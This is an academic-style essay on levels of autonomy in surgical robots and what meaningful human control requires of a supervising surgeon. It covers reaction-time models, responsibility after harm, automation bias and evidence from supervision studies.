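Nagy and Haidegger adapted their scheme from ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a framework from the US standards agency NIST. ALFUS rates a machine from 1 to 10 on its independence from people, the complexity of its environment and the complexity of its mission. Huang and Messina (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, present it as generic, with possible uses in the military, homeland security and manufacturing. This breadth is its main advantage because it lets people compare very different machines. However, the course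 page *Autonomy levels* describes ALFUS as a model for combining the results of several tests rather than a test itself, and notes drawbacks that prevent its direct use.

*Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery* (Singh, 2022) lists nearly the same three factors: task complexity, the environment, and how much the robot needs to interact with people. All three schemes cover the task, the site and human involvement. Ficuciello and colleagues use the level number for human involvement and add a "how" axis for the method, which is their most distinctive contribution.

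Driving uses a different tool, the operational design domain, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines as the conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". The vocabulary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a system built only for slow traffic on well-maintained, access-controlled freeways in fair weather. Guidance from the University of York also requires the vehicle to detect when these conditions no longer hold, and then hand control back to a driver or reach a state of minimum risk.

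The where axis describes the surgical site but, unlike an operational design domain, does not limit use. STAR's profile includes soft bowel, but it does not specify how much blood or movement should make the robot stop. Such limits are hard to set for a learned robot. Before handing over control in the rabbits, the surgeon compared the instruments' starting state with the range in the human demonstrations. All six measurements were within that range in one of the three successful operations, but only four were in each of the other two. A limit based strictly on the training data would have ruled out those two operations, though two cases are far too few to show that a wider limit would be safe.

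Amoroso and Tamburrini go further for weapons by adding a default rule to the questions of what, where and how. They rank control over a weapon in five steps, from a person selecting every target to a program selecting and attacking targets alone. By default, a person should choose the target, with or without suggestions from a program. Countries may agree on exceptions, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles, if these still meet the conditions for meaningful human control. The surgical version lists which features of the robot should affect the surgeon's control, but it has no default level of control for cases where nobody has agreed on one.

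### Robots without a ranking

The where and how axes have no agreed scale, so they can't be used to rank robots, which makes it harder to compare products or track progress. According to the *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026), participants emphasised that autonomy must be measurable and clinically benchmarked for regulators and the profession to accept it.

Ficuciello and colleagues partly answer the objection themselves. They want to adjust supervision within a level, and to do that it is enough to know that two robots differ in a way that matters.

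A further reply, reconstructed here, is that better scales would not produce a single ranking either. On Nagy and Haidegger's scales, a robot that stops bleeding in a simple silicone model scores 2 for environment and 5 for task. One that removes dead tissue in a living body scores 5 for environment and 3 for task. Neither is ahead on both, so ranking them would require deciding how much each score counts. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* similarly concludes that no single metric is enough and calls for a scorecard covering several areas.

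These replies address ranking but not consistency. Two people can still describe the same robot in different detail, and the missing detail may be important. Yee and colleagues tested one trained policy in simulation and found that it pushed dangerously in 3 of 16 runs when it carried out three movements before planning again, but in 11 of 16 when it carried out only one. Both versions would appear as "imitation learning" in a profile. Until researchers agree on how much detail a "how" entry must include, two honest profiles of the same machine could lead to different decisions about supervision.

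### Are where and how just reliability?

A sceptic could argue that soft tissue and learned control matter only because they make failure more likely. If so, a hospital could ignore both axes and judge a robot by its success rate.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), a paper about AI agents, defines autonomy in roughly this way. An agent's level is the highest task complexity at which its success rate stays above a chosen threshold *H*. If *s*(*c*) is the success rate at complexity *c*, then

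level = max { *c* : *s*(*c*) > *H* }

Complexity here mainly means the number of distinct steps. If a robot has an independent 98% chance of success at each step on a bench and the threshold is 90%, its level is 5, because 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904 and a sixth step would bring the overall chance of success below 0.9. If the chance per step fell to 94% in a living body, the level would fall to 1. This single number includes the effect of the site, and it could include the effect of the method too.

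The best reply to this is also a reconstruction, though it builds on what Ficuciello and colleagues say about vigilance. A success rate gives the frequency of failure, but a supervisor also needs to know what failure looks like and whether she can stop it in time. Let *s* be the robot's success rate and *d* the share of failures that the supervisor catches before they do harm. The rate of harm is then

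(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)

Two robots with *s* = 0.99 are equally reliable, but if the supervisor catches 90% of one robot's failures (*d* = 0.9) and 50% of the other's (*d* = 0.5), they harm 0.1% and 0.5% of patients, respectively. The site and the method both affect *d*. A surgeon can catch a registration error in bone before milling starts, but a learned policy may give no warning when it misreads an image.

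Published success rates can also include the supervisor's work. Singh reports that STAR placed 94.74% of its stitches accurately by itself and 98.1% with 25% human intervention. The second figure measures the combined performance of the robot and the surgeon, so readers cannot infer from it how much supervision the robot needs.

Reliability is also hard to measure before a robot operates, because a policy can match recorded movements closely and still perform badly. Yee and colleagues trained one version of their policy without correcting for the different delays of their sensors. Its average error on recordings was 0.138, slightly lower than the corrected version's 0.148, but in simulation it lifted the appendix safely in only 3 of 16 runs, compared with 13 for the corrected version.

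The objection is still partly right. If two sites or two methods lead to the same failures, and those failures are equally easy to notice and correct, the distinction between the two is just an engineering detail, because it doesn't affect what the supervisor does.

### Harm, time pressure and skill

None of the three axes records how severe an error would be or whether anyone could reverse it. A bone mill could therefore have the same profile in the thigh bone as in a vertebra.

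Ficuciello and colleagues appeal to the duty not to harm patients, but they do not answer this objection. They could reply that a full account of what is automated and where in the body already implies the harm. For example, "drills bone two millimetres from the spinal cord" leaves little doubt about the danger. The weapons version of the scheme supports this reply, because Amoroso and Tamburrini treat whether the targets are people or equipment as part of "what".

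The reply works only if whoever writes the profile thinks to mention the spinal cord. A safer profile would have a separate entry for the worst plausible error and whether a surgeon could repair it.

The three axes also leave out time pressure. The rabbit system's controller allowed its instruments to move at up to 50 mm a second, while the kidney robot that Kilmer and colleagues built cut at 2 mm a second. At those speeds, the instruments would travel 25 mm and 1 mm respectively in half a second. Both robots worked on soft material and used learned software. For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini put the time frame of an attack under "where". A surgical profile could likewise include the robot's speed and its distance to the nearest vulnerable structure under "where".

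Ficuciello and colleagues discuss the surgeon's skill, which is not a property of the robot, outside the three axes. They note that automated microsurgery could help less experienced surgeons, but ask whether those surgeons could supervise it as well as an expert. They also treat emergencies separately, as a question of when human control is appropriate.

This suggests a good reply, although they do not present it as one. The profile describes the machine, so it should stay the same whether the robot's supervisor is an expert or a trainee. The right form of control also depends on the supervisor and the patient, so the three axes alone cannot determine it.

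### Models that change after the description

Kim and colleagues hope that each human correction will help SRT-H improve. A profile written before such an update may then be wrong. The profile may also stay the same, because SRT-H would still clip and cut gallbladders by imitation learning, even though it might behave quite differently in a particular situation. The second case is more dangerous because the profile would give a supervisor no reason to reassess the system.

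Ficuciello and colleagues come closest to this problem when they consider robots that learn from strategies generated by other robots instead of by surgeons. They worry that surgeons would find such strategies harder to understand, but they do not discuss updates to a robot already in use. They could reply that each profile should be attached to a specific software version, with a record of the tests it has passed, and that the tests should be repeated after every update.

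How much protection that gives depends on the tests. Yee and colleagues set pass marks in advance for any policy that would operate on a live rabbit. For example, the policy could wrongly request electric current at a rate of no more than 0.05 on recordings not used to train it, and the version they used scored 0.019. But all six versions in their comparison of training data passed, including those trained on only a quarter of the live recordings. Checks like these can block a clearly faulty update, but they may not reveal that a new version is worse than the one it replaces.

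## What control the surgeon must keep at each level

Someone in the operating theatre must be able to judge what the robot is doing and stop it, however thoroughly the hospital has tested its software. Ficuciello and colleagues work out what this requires of the surgeon at levels 0 to 3. Their standard, meaningful human control, comes from a campaign against autonomous weapons.

### The fire button

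The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase, according to UNIDIR's *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. The British government had promised that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) welcomes the promise but points out how little it rules out. Someone sets at least some limits on the mission of even a fully autonomous weapon, so every weapon is under human control in a weak sense. The group wanted people to control each individual attack, and it listed three minimum requirements:

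- Information: the operator knows enough about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the likely effects of the attack.
- Action: a person has to do something to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gives an example, quoted by Ficuciello and colleagues, of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. She takes part in every attack but has no basis for refusing one. A surgeon would be in the same position if she approved every plan a robot showed her without being able to tell a good plan from a bad one. Ficuciello and colleagues say the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude this kind of perfunctory approval.

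The same paper describes control that a person exercises in advance. A commander launches a sensor-fused weapon at an area she has chosen. The weapon searches the area for a signal such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strikes the first match. The commander cannot redirect it after the launch, but if the area is small and the search is short, she can know whether anything else there, such as a school bus, gives off similar heat. Surgeons control robots in this way whenever they outline the region in which a robot may cut. The outline stays accurate on bone while the bone keeps still, but in the abdomen another organ can slide into the region after the surgeon has outlined it.

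Article 36 (2014) later described existing practice as human control over "when, where and how weapons are used". A commander makes these decisions, whereas the "where" and "how" axes describe a robot. The two are related because a surgeon makes the same kind of decision when she chooses a particular robot for a particular site.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" came into wide use before people agreed on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that engineers could not design for such control because nobody had a detailed theory of it, and develops one from the philosophy of free will.

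Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go out and help a person in the street but be unable to, so the process behind his behaviour does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that someone else put there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine and the people around it as a single decision process and set two conditions for it.

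The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a robot is helping to remove a gallbladder. The surgeon wants it to clip the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and to leave the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel. Let *C* be the statement that the tube in the clip applier is the cystic duct. The system tracks the surgeon's reason if two things hold across the range of anatomy it is likely to meet:

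- If *C* were true, the robot would clip the tube.
- If *C* were false, the robot would not clip it.

This test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and a system with a good record can still fail it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. A gallbladder robot could similarly learn to clip whichever tube is on the left. It would succeed in every patient whose cystic duct was on the left, but clip the wrong tube when the duct was elsewhere.

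Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for systems that work by probability and accept that someone must set a threshold for how reliable the response has to be. They also note that tracking depends on who is using the system. An experienced crew can still work out how much fuel they have from a gauge that always reads 10% too high, but a crew that does not know about the error will get it wrong. Similarly, a robot that always cuts a millimetre too deep could be controllable for a team that has worked with it for years but dangerous for a visiting surgeon.

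The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

The same person must meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose a robot's engineers know that its image recognition fails with a certain endoscope, but they assume that surgeons will judge when the robot is safe to use. The surgeon accepts that she is responsible for the operation but doesn't know about the endoscope problem. The condition fails because no one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

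Neither condition requires anyone to watch the robot. The system may track the reasons of its designers or of regulators, so a robot could in principle be under meaningful human control with no surgeon in the room. Ficuciello and colleagues cite this account but do not apply its two conditions. For the levels they analyse, they normally expect a surgeon to be present and able to override the robot.

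The two approaches can still be compatible. A robot that reliably avoids the common bile duct leaves the surgeon less to do. If the robot is unreliable, she has to notice that it is about to clip that duct and stop it herself, which requires time, information, competence and authority.

A system can also satisfy both conditions and still be used to do something wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, which is why she is culpable. A surgeon could likewise have full control over a robot and use it for an operation the patient does not need.

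### Why the level cannot settle how much control is enough

Ficuciello and colleagues do not set out their central argument in numbered steps, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

1. A surgeon's control is meaningful only if she has enough time, information, competence and authority to judge and change what the robot does.
2. How much is enough depends on how predictable the surgical site and the robot's method are.
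3. Robots on the same level differ in both.
4. So the level alone cannot fix the control that a robot requires.

Step 1 is close to a definition, and simple cases support each part of it. The person at the fire button lacks information. A trainee who sees a mistake but may not press the stop button lacks authority. A surgeon who has never done the operation by hand may lack the competence to recognise the mistake. An expert with half a second to react lacks time. Step 3 is a factual claim, and ROBODOC and STAR illustrate it.

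Most of the weight therefore falls on step 2. A simple model, which is not in the 2019 paper, shows why it is plausible for time. Suppose the surgeon looks at the robot every *T* seconds and needs *r* seconds to notice an error and stop it. If something goes wrong just after a look, the error continues for *T* + *r* seconds. If the instrument and a vulnerable structure are *m* millimetres apart and approach each other at *v* millimetres a second, the surgeon can prevent contact only if

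*T* < *m*/*v* − *r*

If the gap is 6 mm and the surgeon takes 1 second to react, she has to look at least every 5 seconds when a bone mill drifts at 1 mm a second. If soft tissue slides towards the instrument at 4 mm a second, she has to look every half second, which amounts to watching continuously. At 10 mm a second, the gap closes in 0.6 seconds, so she can't react in time even if she never looks away.

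The formula does not include the level of autonomy. The site affects *v* and *m*. The method affects *r* because a surgeon takes longer to recognise an error if she does not know what the robot was going to do. If the reaction time rose from 1 second to 3 in the bone example, she would have to look every 3 seconds instead of every 5.

A hospital could let the level determine the surgeon's control by supervising every robot at that level as strictly as the hardest one to supervise, but this would use up the surgeon's limited attention on robots that do not need it. Strict supervision would also fail for the hardest robots if no amount of watching is enough for them. They would then need a different safeguard, such as a lower speed or an automatic stop.

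The conclusion is only that the levels are insufficient, not that they should be abandoned. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) go a little further and call any single ordered scale of autonomy insufficient, partly because such a scale lacks context.

### The duties at each level

At level 0, the design of the robot gives the surgeon control. Even when the computer scales or filters her movements, she has time to see whether the result is what she intended, so Ficuciello and colleagues consider the requirement plainly met. In microsurgery, however, she may intend a movement that her unaided hand could not make, so she still controls the robot but depends on it to make that movement.

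At level 1, a virtual fixture may act against the surgeon's intention, so she must be able to override the robot's corrections, with enough time and information to do so well. Ficuciello and colleagues also expect her to check a boundary more closely if the robot generated it.

Being able to override the robot's boundary helps the surgeon only when it resists her in safe tissue. If it fails to resist near a nerve, she has to recognise the danger from the anatomy.

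At level 2, the surgeon has to watch the robot and be ready to override it promptly. Ficuciello and colleagues conclude from comparing ROBODOC and STAR that she probably has to look more often in soft tissue and judge how well the robot is adapting. That judgment can be difficult, because a stitch that lands away from its original position may be a mistake or a correct response to the bowel moving.

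At level 3, the surgeon must decide whether to accept a strategy that the robot has generated. To do this, she must understand the reasons for it and compare it with the alternatives in the time available. For example, a robot might propose joining two ends of bowel with either 20 closely spaced stitches or 14 more widely spaced ones. If the software recommends the wider spacing because the tissue has a poor blood supply, the surgeon needs to know this to judge between the two patterns.

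Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that robots may need to explain their strategies, particularly learned ones. They connect this with explainable AI, which is research on systems that give people understandable reasons for their outputs. They leave it to surgeons and engineers to decide what kind of explanation, if any, to require from a robot.

A surgeon can sometimes check a plan without knowing how the software produced it, which is one reason not to require an explanation for every plan. For a radiation plan, she can look at the dose that each organ would receive. An explanation is more useful when she can't judge a plan by looking at it, as with the stitches. It also has to describe accurately why the software made its choice. A plausible story produced afterwards would make the surgeon more confident without giving her better information.

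### The combinations that the 2019 paper leaves out

At each level, Ficuciello and colleagues discuss in detail either where in the body automation is used or how it works, but not both. They mention the other only in passing, for example when they note that complex surgical sites can make strategies harder to judge.

| Level | Axis they develop | What they compare | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
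| 1 | How | Boundaries that a surgeon drew and boundaries that the robot generated | The same kind of boundary in bone and in soft tissue |
| 2 | Where | Milling bone and sewing bowel | Rule-based and learned robots at the same kind of site |
| 3 | How | Strategies that a surgeon can understand and strategies that she cannot | The same kind of strategy at a still site and a moving one |

Filling the gaps is an extension of their scheme, and they have not endorsed the results.

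At level 1, what the surgeon must check also depends on the site. A surgeon who draws a boundary around a nerve in a vertebra can rely on it as long as the vertebra stays registered, but if she draws one around a blood vessel in the abdomen, she has to keep checking that the vessel has not moved away from it. A learned boundary that follows the vessel could need less checking than a hand-drawn one that does not, so learned boundaries do not necessarily demand more of the surgeon.

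At level 2, the missing dimension is the method of automation. The table lists one robot for each combination of body site and method, along with the extra checks that combination may need.

| Site | Stored plan or engineers' rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bone | ROBODOC: check the registration and watch for movement of the bone | ArthroCut: also compare each cut with the surgical plan before it starts |
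| Soft tissue | STAR: keep checking that the robot is tracking the tissue and adapting its plan correctly | Rabbit appendectomy system: also check for unfamiliar conditions and confirm each irreversible step |

ArthroCut applies a learned policy to bone, whereas earlier work on surgical autonomy had largely concentrated on soft tissue, according to its developers, Lu and colleagues. The policy produces what they call "verifiable motion primitives", which are small standard movements that can be checked. A surgeon has a reasonable chance of using such a check on bone, because if the proposed cut is in the right place and the bone is still, the cut will still be in the right place a few seconds later. In soft tissue, the same check may be out of date by the time the instrument arrives. A rigid site therefore makes up for some of the unpredictability of a learned method.

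A learned method also changes what the surgeon looks for. She knows that STAR's plan depends on the markers in the bowel, so she can check whether the robot is following them. She usually doesn't know what a learned policy depends on, so she has to judge the movement by its result and look for differences from the conditions in which the developers tested the policy. Some differences that matter, such as the new endoscope in the rabbit study, may seem trivial to her.

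At level 3, the site affects how long the surgeon's approval remains valid. She can reasonably let the robot complete an approved plan for milling bone, but soft tissue may change shape after the first cut, so the plan she approved may no longer fit. She can then approve each new plan, as the supervisor did in the experiment on model kidneys, or approve a rule for changing the plan within limits. Approving a rule saves time but requires her to understand how the robot will apply it.

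The AI assistant that Wang and colleagues designed may vary its movements only within pre-approved safety limits. In soft tissue, those limits should be tighter or expire sooner because the anatomy changes.

A hospital could write the results as if-then rules. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini for such rules for weapons. The "if" part covers the mission, the place and the method, and the "then" part gives the human control that they require. A surgical rule could say that if a learned policy is about to cut soft tissue, the surgeon must confirm what is in the cutting instrument before the current comes on.

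Calvert writes that no explicit framework for applying meaningful human control in healthcare exists yet, because a clear human controller is always in charge. The duties that Ficuciello and colleagues describe are at least the beginnings of one. Calvert's reason is also insufficient, since a person who is clearly in charge of a weapon's fire button may not have meaningful control over the weapon.

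### A learned policy that cuts soft tissue

The hardest case at level 2 is a robot that uses a learned policy to cut soft tissue, as in the operations on live rabbits. The four parts of meaningful control suggest what a surgeon would need if such a robot operated on a patient.

Time to react is the hardest thing to give the surgeon. At the rabbit system's speed limit of 50 mm a second, the instruments would cross a 10 mm gap in 0.2 seconds, before a surgeon could press a stop button. Even if she stopped the robot during a cut, she could not undo what it had already cut. The robot should therefore move slowly near vulnerable structures and wait for her before every irreversible step.

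Before she allows a step, the surgeon also needs a clear view of the tissue in the instrument's jaw and of what lies behind it, and a warning if the equipment or the patient's anatomy differs from what the developers tested. If she had only a light showing that the robot is ready, she would be pressing the fire button without enough information to judge the step.

Experience with conventional surgery teaches the surgeon enough anatomy to recognise the wrong tissue, but to be competent here she also has to know how this particular policy tends to fail.

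To keep authority, the surgeon needs a control that the policy cannot bypass, such as the operator's interlock on the electric current in the rabbit system.

The tracking condition shows why this human gate was so important. The automatic gate checked for a closed jaw, so it would have responded the same way whether the jaw held the appendix or a fold of healthy bowel. The policy may have picked up the difference from the images, but if it had made a mistake, only a person looking at the tissue could have caught it.

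Too many confirmations can weaken the safeguard. If the robot asked for permission every two seconds, the surgeon might start to approve without looking. It makes sense to keep confirmations for steps that the surgeon could not easily undo. With a robot that grasps, lifts and cuts, the surgeon would usually confirm before the cut and watch continuously during the rest.

These requirements leave the robot with a narrow task. The *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* similarly predicts that people will keep leading complex surgery on deformable tissue for the foreseeable future. It describes robots that carry out limited subtasks under a surgeon's supervision as the most realistic arrangement in the near term. If even a narrow task leaves the surgeon without enough time or information, the scheme implies that the robot should not perform it at level 2. The surgeon could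 go back to steering the instrument, perhaps with the help of a virtual fixture.

### Responsibility before and after harm

Ficuciello and colleagues call the surgeon's duties at each level prospective responsibilities, meaning what she ought to do or attend to during an operation. These duties are a basis for training, including training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own contrary judgment. Retrospective responsibility is what the surgeon answers for after something has gone wrong.

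For Ficuciello and colleagues, the second depends on the first. A surgeon might be responsible for harm that an autonomous robot caused if she failed to exercise control properly and the harm might have been averted had she done so. Suppose a robot sewing bowel pulls a stitch too tight and tears the wall:

- The tear develops over ten seconds while the surgeon is looking away. She neglected her duty and could have stopped the robot, so she is responsible.
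- The tear takes a fifth of a second while she is looking away. She still neglected her duty, and others can criticise her for it, but watching would not have prevented the tear.
- The tear happens while she is watching as carefully as the duty requires. She can rebut the accusation by showing this, and the responsibility may lie with someone else.

The surgeon would nearly always be to blame if "might have been averted" meant that perfect attention and instant reactions might have prevented the harm. A fairer standard is what a competent surgeon would have noticed and done in the time available. This standard concerns moral responsibility, and courts may allocate legal liability differently.

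A surgeon who could not have prevented a harm when it happened may still be responsible for an earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a drunk driver, who cannot drive safely at the time of the accident but chose to drink beforehand. In surgery, the earlier choice could be agreeing to supervise a robot without first training on it.

Responsibility can also pass to other people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a pilot who is supposed to check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, such as avoid a collision. He has to rely on designers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check. If one of them has failed in a duty and he has not, responsibility for an accident may pass to that person. Designers also have a duty not to make his check unreasonably difficult.

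A surgeon has a similar duty before she operates. She can try the stop control, find out under what conditions the developers tested the robot, and refuse to use it if she is not satisfied. The manufacturer has to provide this information in a form she can use. Ficuciello and colleagues also want to divide duties among doctors, hospitals, engineers, manufacturers and others according to their competence and role, but they work out only the surgeon's duties in detail.

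### The surgeon as scapegoat

Critics may suspect that a human supervisor is there mainly to take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses well-known accidents with automated systems and the news coverage of them, and describes how people can wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had only limited control over the system. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. MIT Technology Review reports that in Elish's version, the person protects the technology by taking the blame, acting as a "liability sponge".

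The danger in surgery is that a hospital could buy a robot that moves too fast for anyone to stop, put a surgeon beside it and write in its procedures that she is in control. After an accident, the record would show that she had a stop button and did not press it in time, even though no one could have.

According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, human control should act as a fail-safe, secure accountability, and ensure that moral agents make the decisions that seriously affect people. The surgeon in the example provides someone to hold accountable but cannot act as a fail-safe, and it is only fair to hold her accountable if she can.

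Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reach a similar result by comparing a person's responsibility, authority and ability. They adopt a principle from earlier research on human-machine systems, which in simplified form is

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should not be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. This rule is a useful test, although responsibility, authority and ability have no common unit of measurement. If a robot moves too fast for the surgeon beside it to stop it in time, she has the authority to stop it but not the ability, so the arrangement fails the test however attentive she is.

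A surgeon can also lose authority while keeping the same responsibility, which is unfair to her even if she is as skilled as before. The review *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) states that the surgeon, or sometimes the anaesthetist, is still ultimately responsible for the patient's safety. It also warns that decisions made by AI could weaken the surgeon's authority and leave people unsure who is in charge.

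Dividing responsibility by type of decision would help. In the design by Wang and colleagues, the surgeon remains responsible for decisions about tasks, such as whether to pull a flap of tissue taut. This implies that the people who set the safety limits should answer for small movements within those limits. But the surgeon also has final authority over the robot, including an emergency stop. If a hospital therefore held her responsible for every movement she could theoretically have stopped, she would again be blamed for faults that were not hers.

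The scheme that Ficuciello and colleagues propose offers surgeons some protection because it specifies their duties in advance. A surgeon who can show that she carried them out has a defence, but this works only if the duties are feasible. A surgeon can reasonably be expected to override a slow bone mill promptly, but she cannot override an instrument that can reach an artery in 0.2 seconds. Before the robot goes into use, someone other than the surgeon should therefore check that competent surgeons can perform each duty in realistic conditions. If they cannot, whoever assigned the duty is at fault.

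Some patients may be harmed even though the surgeon, the engineers and the hospital all did what they should. Conventional surgery also has complications that are nobody's fault, so the lack of anyone to blame does not prove that control was missing. The tracing condition is a better test. The harm may be an ordinary complication if someone understood the risk and knowingly accepted responsibility for it. If nobody understood what the robot might do, it was never under meaningful human control, and the people who decided to use it are accountable for that decision.

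## Whether surgeons can supervise a robot in practice

The duties that Ficuciello and colleagues give the surgeon are useful only if she can notice an error and stop the robot in time. Suppose an instrument moves in the wrong direction at 5 mm a second, and the surgeon takes 1 second to notice and another half second to stop it. The instrument travels 7.5 mm in that time.

A healthy common bile duct is usually no more than about 6 or 7 mm wide, so an instrument touching the duct when the error began could go right through it. The 6 mm margin in the kidney experiment by Kilmer and colleagues would not have been enough either. With the same 1.5-second reaction time, the robot could move no faster than about 1.3 mm a second if the overshoot is to stay within 2 mm.

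Half a second is a reasonable guess for how long a surgeon takes to press a stop pedal already under her foot. How long she takes to notice the error is much harder to guess. She will probably see a sudden jerk at once, but an instrument moving smoothly towards the wrong tube looks as if it is working properly. She has to recognise the anatomy before she knows that anything is wrong, and the instrument travels another 5 mm with every extra second.

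### What researchers have measured

*Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed experiments on robots that assist a surgeon autonomously, for instance by moving the camera or pulling tissue taut. It rejected 41 of the 96 papers assessed in full because they had no data on how the people working with the robot performed or felt. Of the 32 studies included, about 70% concerned the camera. Most (62%) used artificial models of the body, and the rest used simulations or tissue removed from the body.

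The results were generally favourable. In a study with ten participants, a camera that adapted to the phase of the task shortened the task by about 25%. Other studies found lower workload, less physical strain or more confident users. But Colan and colleagues do not tabulate how long surgeons needed to take over, or what share of the robot's errors they caught.

Many of the experiments are also small. *Task segmentation based on transition state clustering for surgical robot assistance* (2024) tested a robot that adjusted the position of a tool for its operator. It reports that this assistance cut the average time by about 13% and mental workload by about 27%, but the participants were four people aged 20 to 25 with no surgical training. Such a test can show that the assistance works, but it is weak evidence that it would help surgeons.

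*A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a robot that clears blood by itself while the surgeon teleoperates the main instruments. Participants finished faster and found the task less demanding than when they also controlled the suction tool.

*Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload* (2026) reports a study of software that automatically framed the camera picture during real operations at Union Hospital in Wuhan. The team used an eye tracker and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, and found that the surgeons' workload fell. This is better evidence than a bench test because the surgeons were treating patients.

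Lower workload does not necessarily mean better supervision. A surgeon with spare attention might check the robot or think about something else. In these studies she was also operating herself, with the robot assisting. She knows immediately if an automatic camera points the wrong way, because she can no longer see what she is doing, but she may not notice so easily if a robot is cutting the wrong tissue.

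One camera study in the review found that less experienced surgeons benefited more from the automation and rated it easier to use. This could be a problem for supervision, since the surgeons who gain most from a robot's help may be the least able to recognise its mistakes.

The best experiment on how surgeons respond to a faulty robot concerns ordinary teleoperation. Desir, Gopal and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Malfunction Checklist*, gave simulated da Vinci faults to 31 trainee and senior surgeons. They randomly assigned some to use a checklist based on recordings from operating theatres and the robot's service history. The checklist cut the time to resolve the third fault by 43%, which suggests that preparation makes a large difference. But the trial measured how quickly surgeons fixed a malfunction, and a supervisor's harder job is to notice an error when the robot seems to be working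 normally.

### Stopping the robot and taking over

A surgeon can stop a robot with one press of a button, but to take over she has to know where each instrument is, what it is holding and which steps remain. If the robot has cut an artery before closing the last clip, stopping it leaves the patient bleeding until someone seals the artery.

Research on self-driving cars gives some idea of how people take over from a machine. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* describes a test with 26 people in a driving simulator at 70 mph, where requests to take control came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. Drivers who had been doing another task took longer to respond, and response times varied widely. Professor Stanton, one of the researchers, said designers have to accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median. The same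 applies to a surgical robot, because if its speed allows just enough time for the median response, about half of all responses will come too late.

*Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants used a da Vinci surgeon's console, connected to a driving simulator, to take emergency control of a car. The study is about situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them, which a surgeon needs as much as a driver does. However, an experiment with a simulated car cannot show how long a surgeon would need to take over an operation.

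Response times from driving studies probably do not carry over to surgery. A surgeon who is watching the tissue closely might respond faster than a driver who has been reading. She might also respond more slowly, because anatomy is harder to interpret than a road, or because she is at the operating table and the controls are across the room. The general pattern, that people differ a lot and that other work slows them down, is more likely to hold.

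Experience also affects when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants supervised a robot travelling through areas with obstacles and could redirect it by placing waypoints. Novices intervened early, while intermediate and expert operators waited until the robot ran into difficulty. Experts guided it away from trouble more consistently than the others, who often misplaced waypoints and sent the robot on unnecessary detours.

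Waiting to intervene is sensible when a robot can back out of a dead end, but a surgical robot cannot undo a cut. This experiment did not involve surgery, so it is unknown whether expert surgeons have the same habit. If they do, they may have to learn to intervene earlier than feels natural.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

The most relevant evidence on automation bias comes from doctors who read medical images with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the benefits and harms. In a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,934 participants, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. In smaller experiments, however, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

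These findings are compatible because the AI is usually right. Suppose a doctor working alone reads 80% of images correctly. With an AI that is right on 90% of images, she reads 95% of those correctly but only 40% of the ones the AI gets wrong. Her overall accuracy is then

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895

Her overall accuracy has risen from 80% to almost 90%, although it has halved on the images where the AI needed correcting. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a good average result is poor evidence of good supervision, since a supervisor is there for the cases that the machine gets wrong.

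Some surgical supervision closely resembles reading medical images. If a robot labels a tube as the cystic duct and the surgeon has to confirm the label, she is reading an image with an AI's suggestion on it, probably under more time pressure than a radiologist. I expect automation bias there unless someone shows otherwise.

Watching a robot move is less like a radiologist's work, because the surgeon can see the effects of an error as they develop, and a radiologist usually can't.

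An AI that misses a cancer also has a counterpart in surgery, which is a virtual fixture that fails to resist near a nerve.

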